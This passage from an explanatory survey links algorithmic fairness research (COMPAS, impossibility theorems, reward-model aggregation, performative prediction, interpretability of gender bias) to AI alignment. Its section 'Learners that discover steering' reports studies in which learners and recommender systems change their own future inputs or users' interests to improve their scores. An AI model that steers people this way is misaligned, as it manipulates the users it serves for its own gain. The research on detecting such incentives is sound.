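| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A different tool could have false-positive and miss rates of 20% in both groups. In group 2 it would flag 160 reoffenders and 160 other people, so only half of those flagged would be reoffenders, compared with 80% in group 1.

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The paper's first version, Chouldechova (2016), gives false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and miss rates of 28% and 48%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so those labeled high-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups. If white defendants had had the same precision and miss rate as Black defendants,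 their false-positive rate would have been 28%, still below the 45% for Black defendants. The data error that Barenstein found inflated the reoffending rates, but the argument holds as long as the rates differ.

If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who do not reoffend. Among defendants who do reoffend, the gap would be 2.4 months in the same direction. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a false positive may benefit the defendant.

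### The same conflict for probability scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about scores expressed as probabilities. It considers three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend.

Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

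(1 − p) · x + p · y = p

With a base rate of 50%, this means x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, it means x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can also meet all the conditions, though the score is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

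The theorem holds regardless of where the data came from, whether the score uses group membership, or whether a program or a judge produces it. The conflict remains even if the scorer knows the exact probability of reoffending for every combination of features.

Chouldechova's result has a further exception, because it concerns only one cutoff. A tool that flags half of each group's reoffenders and nobody else has perfect precision, no false positives and equal miss rates, whatever the base rates. The tool fails the test of Kleinberg and colleagues because calibration also applies to unflagged people. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a third of the unflagged people in the first group would reoffend, and a ninth in the second.

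Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision. The 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper treated calibration as if it did, but the 2017 version separates the two criteria. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 0.5 or 0.9. If 80% of the flagged people in one group score 0.9, precision for that group is 82%. If only 20% of the flagged people in the other group score 0.9, precision there is 58%, even though each score is accurate for both groups.

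Neither theorem determines which criterion to drop. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and argues in the 2016 version of her paper that equal error rates are desirable in some uses even if they require sacrificing calibration.

### Combining preferences that conflict

The conflict is different for a reward model, because its raters may disagree about which answer is better. Economists have studied such problems since Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one complete and consistent group ranking. Such a rule should work for every set of individual rankings and respect unanimous preferences. Its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no rule meets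 all these conditions.

The standard loss for reward models gives up the condition about pairs. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If every rater compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons, A six and C two. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unrestricted reward model ranks answers by these totals, a voting method called the Borda count. B therefore comes first, although a majority prefers A to B and A would have come first if nobody had been shown C.

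Ge and colleagues argue that the usual method suits raters who make random errors about a shared truth, but not raters whose values differ. They test reward learning against two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce it, the reward model does.

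The Borda count always satisfies the first condition but can violate the second. Ge and colleagues prove that reward learning can violate both when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Their result holds for the standard loss and many other convex losses.

A smaller version of their construction shows how. It has four answers, each with two features. Two-thirds of the raters weight the features 1 and 3, and the other third weight them −1 and 0. The last column comes from minimising the standard loss over every rater's comparison of every pair of answers.

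| Answer | Features | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but R gets the higher reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains such failures as competition for a limited budget. Raters disagree about P and Q, which keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different answers then dominate the loss, while ranking R above S adds almost nothing to it. The mistake also does almost no harm in this example, because even with a weak drift penalty of β = 0.1, it shifts the odds between R and S by only about 2%.

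Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a larger reward model can still violate unanimous preferences, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of any fixed width. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters, which makes unanimity more likely than it is among thousands of people. For weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, including comparisons that cover all directions of the feature space evenly, but majority consistency can still fail.

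A different procedure from Ge and colleagues can meet both conditions, though. They count how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fill the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-count answer that some weighted sum of features could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. This assumes that each rater's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

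*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and adds a separate correction to each answer's reward, keeping the total correction as small as the conditions allow. New answers have no correction, so only the weighted sum can score them after training. A second version therefore also penalises the weighted sum's mistakes. On one dataset from real annotators, it violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than standard training.

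### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside, partly because an AI system might be able to compare how strongly people feel. The paper turns instead to choices that affect how many people will exist, and borrows several theorems from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest combines four principles, which can be illustrated with made-up levels of welfare:

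1. Some population of very well-off people, say at level 100, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, say at level 3.
2. Raising the well-off people to level 101 and adding people at level 1 does not make things worse.
3. If the added people are numerous enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at level 2.
4. Raising all of them from level 2 to level 3 is better.

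The last three principles imply that the huge population at level 3 is better than the original one, which contradicts the first principle, so no complete and consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four.

Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not have a fully ordered objective, even one learned from people. A system could instead leave some comparisons undecided, but it would have to leave at least two undecided in any such cycle. Or it could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one principle has a 25% chance or more of being violated. When the system is unsure, it could ask for human supervision.

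These theorems concern populations of different sizes, so they are relevant to a health service that allocates fertility treatment but not to a chatbot choosing between two answers for the same users. Eckersley conjectures that other competing goals will produce similar theorems. He cites the papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues as early examples from fairness research, but does not use either in a proof.

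### Which resemblances are mathematical?

| Result | Assumptions | What cannot be guaranteed together |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova | Yes-or-no labels; different base rates; precision strictly between 0 and 1 | Equal precision, false-positive rates and miss rates |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Probability scores; different base rates; imperfect prediction | Calibration in each group, and equal average scores for people with the same outcome |
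| Arrow | At least three options; any individual rankings; a complete, consistent group ranking | Respect for unanimity, independence from other options, and no dictator |
| Arrhenius, in Eckersley | A complete, consistent ranking of populations of different sizes | The four principles about welfare |
| Ge and colleagues | Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features; weights that minimise a convex loss | Either Pareto optimality or majority consistency, even alone |

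The two fairness theorems are closely related mathematically, since both follow from counting the same people in two ways. Arrow's and Arrhenius's theorems both require a complete and consistent ranking. The two pairs resemble each other only in showing that attractive conditions conflict. Perfect prediction would remove the fairness conflict, whereas Arrow's theorem already assumes that everyone's ranking is known. Eckersley's remedy doesn't work for COMPAS, because the same arithmetic applies to a score that expresses more doubt. The failure that Ge and colleagues identified affects one family of training methods, and another method avoids it.

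### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises average loss, which favours the largest group when groups conflict. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This resembles John Rawls's difference principle, on which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Before group DRO, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), which cites Rawls, had applied distributionally robust optimisation to fairness.

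Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails when applied naively to large neural networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. Group DRO then has no worst group to improve, even though some groups still do badly on new data. When the researchers also limited how closely the network could fit the training data, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

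In alignment, the groups are people with different preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model leaves a gap between what a group gets and what a model tailored to it would provide. Their lower bound on this gap grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In one experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive sentiment and the minority preferred brevity. The output of a model trained on a single reward became very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity.

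The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it has little in common with the theorems above. When groups want different things, any single policy will serve at least one group less well than a policy tailored to that group. This includes the policy the paper recommends, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The paper's algorithm finds the groups by sorting the comparisons into clusters and learning a reward model for each, so nobody has to label the raters.

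Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from known groups and build on group DRO directly. (Their method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often refers to an unrelated training method.) They also do without a separate reward model, and use *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The loss for group g is

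L_g(π) = −E[log σ(β · (log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))))]

where the average runs over that group's comparisons, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers. It is small when training has made the preferred answer relatively more likely than it was in the original model. The full objective is

min over π of [max over α of Σ α_g · L_g(π)]

where the weights α_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. In practice the algorithm raises a group's weight gradually as its losses accumulate, much as a Lagrange multiplier rises while a system exceeds its limit.

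Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that always prefers answer A to answer B, and 20% from a group that always prefers B. The model has no information about which group it is serving, so it uses a single probability, q, that A is preferred. Ordinary training sets q to 0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. The robust objective raises the minority's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and sets q to 0.5, so both groups have a loss of 0.69. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and the model rates the two answers equally, which neither group wanted.

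Ramesh and colleagues remove this conflict by stating the group in the prompt. On a collection of opinions from different countries, their method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the imbalance in losses. But the model then tailors its answers to the group, which Demir and colleagues tried to prevent for requests where race or gender should make no difference.

A group's loss can also be high even when the model isn't neglecting that group. If the members of one group are evenly split on every question, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.69. The algorithm may keep adding weight to a group it cannot help while others get worse results. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative, and also consider a compromise between optimizing for the worst group and optimizing for the average.

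### Learning who counts as similar

*Individual fairness* requires a system to treat similar people similarly, without naming groups. This is hard to apply because someone has to define "similar". *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn the definition from experts. For example, a doctor might see three chest X-rays and say whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence of pneumonia.

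They model the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies reward models:

P(i is closer to j than to k) = σ(d²(i, k) − d²(i, j))

Here d is the distance between two cases. If the squared distances are 1 to j and 3 to k, the expert picks j about 88% of the time. A reward model learns how good each answer is from such choices, while this method learns how much each difference between people matters:

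d²(i, j) = (x_i − x_j)ᵀ K (x_i − x_j)

The vector x_i lists the features of case i, and training learns the matrix K. If K were diagonal, each diagonal entry would be the weight on one squared difference.

Gradient descent could get stuck if it started from a poor guess, so the algorithm first makes rough estimates of all the distances and derives a starting value for K from them. Olson and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks towards zero with more cases and more training steps. In their experiments, a system that was fair according to the learned distance was about as fair according to the true one.

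The proof assumes that all the experts share one true notion of similarity and that their judgments depart from it only by chance. Ge and colleagues reject this assumption for raters whose values differ. If the experts share a prejudice about which patients are alike, the method will learn it. Chouldechova's formula holds for any yes-or-no decision, so it also applies to decisions that satisfy individual fairness.

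The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, so fairness research did not need alignment research to discover it. In the other direction, Olson and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could build a reward model from judgments about which examples are more alike, a kind of feedback people sometimes give in robotics and computer vision.

### Fair treatment of people's claims

With all these methods, someone still has to decide which criterion matters, which groups count or whose judgment of similarity to use. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make that decision central to alignment, which they understand as the fair treatment of people's claims. They accept that people hold different values, and propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process. On this view, a defendant whom a court wrongly labels high-risk and a user whose preferences are lost in an average have the same kind of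 complaint, because each can ask why the system should treat them this way.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, finds relying on a fair process more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that this only replaces the problem of choosing values with the problem of defining a fair process. The theorems partly support this objection. If the process ends in a vote over rankings, Arrow's conditions conflict there too. If it gives priority to the strongest claim, people need a way to compare claims. Still, people often accept a court's or a legislature's procedure while disagreeing about what it should decide, so agreeing on a process may be easier than agreeing on values.

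Großmann also cites work by Eckersley and by Ge and colleagues as evidence that alignment has no well-defined target. The work by Ge and colleagues is weak support for so broad a claim, because they found a rule that satisfies both of their main conditions.

Language models would be unreliable substitutes for the people in such a process. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same questions about dividing goods that 150 people had answered, such as whether one's share of a pirates' treasure was acceptable. The main models they tested agreed with the matching person's answer only 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced ones did no better than smaller ones. The models tended to apply stricter standards of fairness than people. But they almost never accepted a swap that would help someone else at their own expense, which people sometimes did.

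## What happens when a system changes the people it makes decisions about?

Chouldechova's formula takes each group's base rate as fixed, but decisions can change it. If a bank charges risky-looking applicants more interest, the higher payments make them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it predicts. The bank's prediction helps to fulfil itself, but a forecast of light traffic can prove wrong because it encourages more people to drive.

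### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues write D(φ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model φ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is then the average loss of model θ on the data that φ produces. They separate two standards, which coincide when predictions have no influence:

- A model θ is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
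- A model θ is **performatively optimal** if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate faces the data that it would produce.

Suppose a bank gives every applicant the same predicted probability of default, θ, and sets its interest rate accordingly. Applicants then default with probability p = 0.3 + 0.5θ. The average squared-error loss is p(1 − p) + (p − θ)², which simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1θ.

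| Prediction | Applicants who default | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The stable prediction solves θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ, which gives 0.6. The optimal prediction is 1, although a fifth of the applicants then repay. The error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss, but the applicants become more predictable, which cuts the first term from 0.24 to 0.16. The applicants would be best off with a prediction of 0, which has the highest loss.

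Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways to reduce the loss. *Learning* means fitting the current population better, and *steering* means moving the population to where prediction is easier. The bank's whole gain from raising its prediction from 0.6 to 1 comes from steering. Its loss on the current population rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the change in the applicants then lowers it to 0.20.

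Ordinary retraining doesn't achieve this gain. A bank that predicts a default rate of 0.3 sees 45% of applicants default, so it retrains to 0.45, then to 0.525, and each round halves the distance to 0.6. A bank that starts at the optimum sees 80% default and retrains away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how fast the data shift as the model changes, γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how strongly the data and the model affect the slope of the loss. For the bank, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds. Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. For example, if everyone defaults when the prediction is below one half and nobody does otherwise, the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

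At a stable point the data give the bank no reason to doubt its model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A bank that has always predicted 0.6 and seen a 60% default rate can't tell from those data whether its predictions affect defaults. It would have to vary them, ideally at random, to discover that a lower prediction prevents defaults. Because stable models can be far from optimal, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) develop methods in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that minimise the performative risk directly. In this example, such a method would reduce the prediction loss but leave applicants worse off.

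### Lending rules that harm the group they favour

Fairness researchers had already asked what happens to people after a decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends on the basis of a credit score x. Let ρ(x) be the probability that someone with that score repays. Repaying changes the borrower's later score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, so a loan changes it on average by

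Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x))

The bank's expected profit has the same form, with its own gain and loss. People who are refused a loan keep their scores.

In their simulations, repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the score on average if the borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only when that chance is above 80%. A bank that only maximises profit therefore makes no loans that lower scores on average, but fairness rules can lead it to make some.

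A small example with these values shows how. Groups A and B each contain three kinds of applicant:

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Average score change from a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 80% | +52.5 |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | +7.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | −60 |

Demographic parity here means equal lending rates, while *equal opportunity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. If A makes up 18% of applicants, the most profitable policy under each rule is:

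| Rule | Share of A that gets loans | Share of B that gets loans | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 30% | 80% | +15.75 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −7.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 54% | +16.5 |

To satisfy demographic parity, the bank could lend less to B or more to A. Because B is so much larger, the bank keeps its profitable loans to B and accepts losses on A, where many borrowers default. If A made up between 20% and 50% of applicants, the bank would instead lend to 40% of each group. A's average would rise by 16.5 points, though lending to B would halve.

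Liu and colleagues prove more generally that demographic parity lowers A's average score if A is a small enough part of the population and lending to A at B's most profitable rate would lower that score. Equal opportunity can also lower it under a similar condition. If A's good borrowers already get loans more often than B's, equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to A than it would without any rule. There is no general ranking of the two rules.

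They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the changes in score are assumed, so the results are evidence only of what a rule could do.

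The results also depend on accurate scores. If the bank underestimates A's ability to repay, it lends too little to begin with, and fairness rules are more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest that when outcomes can be predicted well, the bank could instead maximise A's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank could lend to 40% of A and keep its lending to B unchanged. A would gain the same 16.5 points as under equal opportunity, but the bank would lose about 3% of its profit instead of about a third.

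This approach requires a causal model of how loans affect borrowers, but not of how race affects people's lives, so it avoids much of the dispute over whether race can be changed on its own.

### Learners that discover steering

The bank that Liu and colleagues describe gains nothing when anyone's score falls. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that do gain from changing their own future inputs. An incentive to change them is *present* if the change would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable learner to act on it, and *hidden* otherwise.

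"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" describes two small tests in which a learner can improve its later results by changing the conditions it will face, but the designers don't want it to. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and so easier to predict. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round, so an agent trained to care only about its current reward should defect.

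Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, learners often failed, although the loss and the rewards were the same as before. A learner may already have benefited from its earlier actions by the time of each comparison, so this selection can favour learners whose actions benefit them later.

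The failure can also occur without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any copying, and cooperated 80–90% of the time in those runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. Its estimated value for cooperation can therefore be about as high as for defection, even though the agent ignores future rewards.

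As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive benefited from any investment. This reduced failures in both tests to close to the level of ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in their news-recommender simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The user population typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. At the same accuracy, recommenders selected by this training changed users' interests more than ordinary ones did only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they changed them less. The simulation is designed so that users' interests change, so the finding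 is about how much change the training method adds.

The bank example connects this to performative prediction. Retraining on the latest data takes the bank to the stable prediction of 0.6. Suppose the bank instead ran many branches in separate towns and kept copying the branch with the lowest loss. A branch that predicted 1 would win, because its loss would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable prediction. Changing how the bank selects models would therefore be enough to make it steer outcomes.

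### Modelling the response and finding the incentive

The instrumental control incentives described earlier have almost the same form as steering. Both compare the loss a decision leads to with the loss the same decision would lead to if people had responded to a different one. In the bank's case, a prediction of 1 leads to a loss of 0.20, but the loss would be 0.40 if applicants behaved as they do under a prediction of 0.6. To remove incentives to manipulate, Farquhar and colleagues proposed objectives that use only the second kind of loss, with a default decision in place of 0.6.

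But even when a system gains nothing from steering people, its decisions can still change them. If the bank starts at 0 and retrains, defaults rise from 30% to 60%, even though each round treats the latest data as fixed. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan affects repayment, which affects both profit and the borrower's score. The score is not on a path to profit, so an influence diagram would show no incentive to lower it. Lending can still lower the score, and detecting that harm requires a model of how borrowers respond.

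An analyst can draw a diagram using only arrows, but must know how strongly people respond to use performative prediction. The basic form of performative prediction also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption fits poorly when a user's opinions depend on years of recommendations, whereas a diagram can include those opinions at each step. Neither framework determines whether a change is good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by preventing crashes.

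*Performative Power* (2022) measures a firm's power over people by how much its available actions could change their data, on average. For a recommender, the data could be what viewers watch or what creators make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain conditions, this power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people instead of learning from their existing data. In one simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none.

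The word "incentive" can cause confusion. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), it means an incentive for the people being scored, who may change their behaviour to get a better result, while in an influence diagram it means an incentive for the system.

### Recent evidence on feedback

Language models also learn from people they may influence. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which people choose models that suit their politics and the models then learn from those users. The researchers draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok and less likely to choose Anthropic's Claude.

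They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair got 90% of its feedback from one party's supporters, and its twin got 90% from the other party's. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, Qwen twins gave different answers 41% of the time, GPT-OSS twins 21% and Mistral twins 12%. Some of these differences may be random, since the researchers did not train any twins on the same mix for comparison. But the average difference followed party lines in all five runs for each model family, which would rarely happen by chance. In a smaller test with one run per condition, replacing each model's feedback with feedback from the whole population reduced disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

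Törnberg and colleagues completed the feedback loop in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models grew when users' preference for political fit and the models' response to feedback were together strong enough to outweigh a pull towards a shared baseline. This resembles Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to settle, but Törnberg and colleagues use neither performative prediction nor influence diagrams. They also have not tested whether real users would notice the differences between the trained twins and choose between them on that basis.

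Each simulated provider's model only moves towards its audience's average opinion, and no provider plans to divide its users. An incentive analysis could therefore find nothing wrong even as the models diverged.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use the performative framework and illustrate their results with real data on predictions that help assign people to job training. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An app's existing users may come to fit its predictions while potential users come to fit them less, so good results on existing users can be misleading about potential ones.

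Researchers are also connecting the framework to fairness between groups. The 2026 review *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that methods for reaching a stable model may implicitly favour models with less variability in their data, which could increase bias. It describes a version of retraining that uses distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-case approach behind group DRO, to protect underrepresented groups.

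*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that some problems fitting the definition of performative prediction have more practical solutions. Pooling feedback may be one such solution, since a developer can do it without estimating how users will respond. Törnberg and colleagues note that someone must still decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

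## What do the two fields share in looking inside models?

An auditor can learn a lot from a model's data, objective and outputs, but researchers with access to the model itself can also study how it computes those outputs. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, or *vector*, and passes it through a stack of layers that change the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Researchers can read any activation, replace it with another value and run the rest of the model from there.

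People studying gender bias in language were early users of two techniques for looking inside models, causal mediation analysis and concept removal. Alignment researchers now use both and sometimes test them on discrimination.

### Locating gender bias in a language model

Mediation analysis separates direct from indirect effects, as in the Berkeley admissions example, where the *mediator* was the choice of department. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Their mediators were neurons (single numbers in an activation vector) and attention heads (components that move information between words).

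They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as

y = P(he) / P(she)

The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", y rose to 13.1. Write y(a, z_b) for the ratio when the prompt contains the word a but the mediator z has the value it would take with the word b. Then

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

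direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues run the model on "man", record the neuron's value, then run the model on "nurse" with that value pasted in. They can observe such nested counterfactuals because they can rerun a model on the same sentence under any intervention, which nobody can do with a person.

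In a small version of GPT-2, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of their combined effect, because their separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3.

The neuron test also measures more than stereotyping. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1, because "man" correctly makes "he" more likely. Some of the neurons may therefore encode gender rather than stereotypes. The test for attention heads isolates stereotyping better. Its prompts include "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Swapping "she" for "he" should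 not change the predictions of a model without stereotypes.

Vig and colleagues took their definitions of direct and indirect effects from Pearl, and they cite counterfactual fairness as the principle that a biased model violates. They suggest studying path-specific effects next.

### From gender bias to stored facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the method to ask where a model stores facts, and they credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits such questions. They ran a larger GPT-2 three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

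1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation vector.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward modules, which process each word separately, and not from the attention heads.

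Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one such module so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, their editing method, ROME, produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Ordinary training restricted to one layer did so in 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. The researchers rely more on a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without changing other facts, while rival methods failed at one or the other.

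Critics doubt that this is enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that such an edit shows neither that the chosen component was necessary nor that it was the best place to edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts do not produce the pattern Meng and colleagues described. ROME also did much worse when the test reversed the edited fact or used a synonym. After an edit, a model may complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but handle related sentences as it did before. The paper concludes that such edits affect brittle patterns of words more than knowledge.

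### Removing a direction

Concept removal assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the vector space. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. The embedding they studied, trained on Google News, completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

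They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found the main direction that the differences share. Call it g, with length 1. To remove it from a word's vector w, they calculate

w′ = w − (w · g) g

where the dot product w · g multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose g is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (1, 0). Then w · g is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 times g leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along g. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6).

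Bolukbasi and colleagues did this only for words that should be neutral, so that "queen" would stay female. They then made the two words in each gendered pair equally close to every neutral word. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before these changes and 6% afterwards. The embedding's scores on standard tests hardly changed.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained after the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Using only the edited vectors, they sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender associations of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the associations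 of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

One response was to repeat the projection. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until prediction failed. This can take dozens of rounds and damage other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one well-chosen projection gave about the same protection as 35 rounds.

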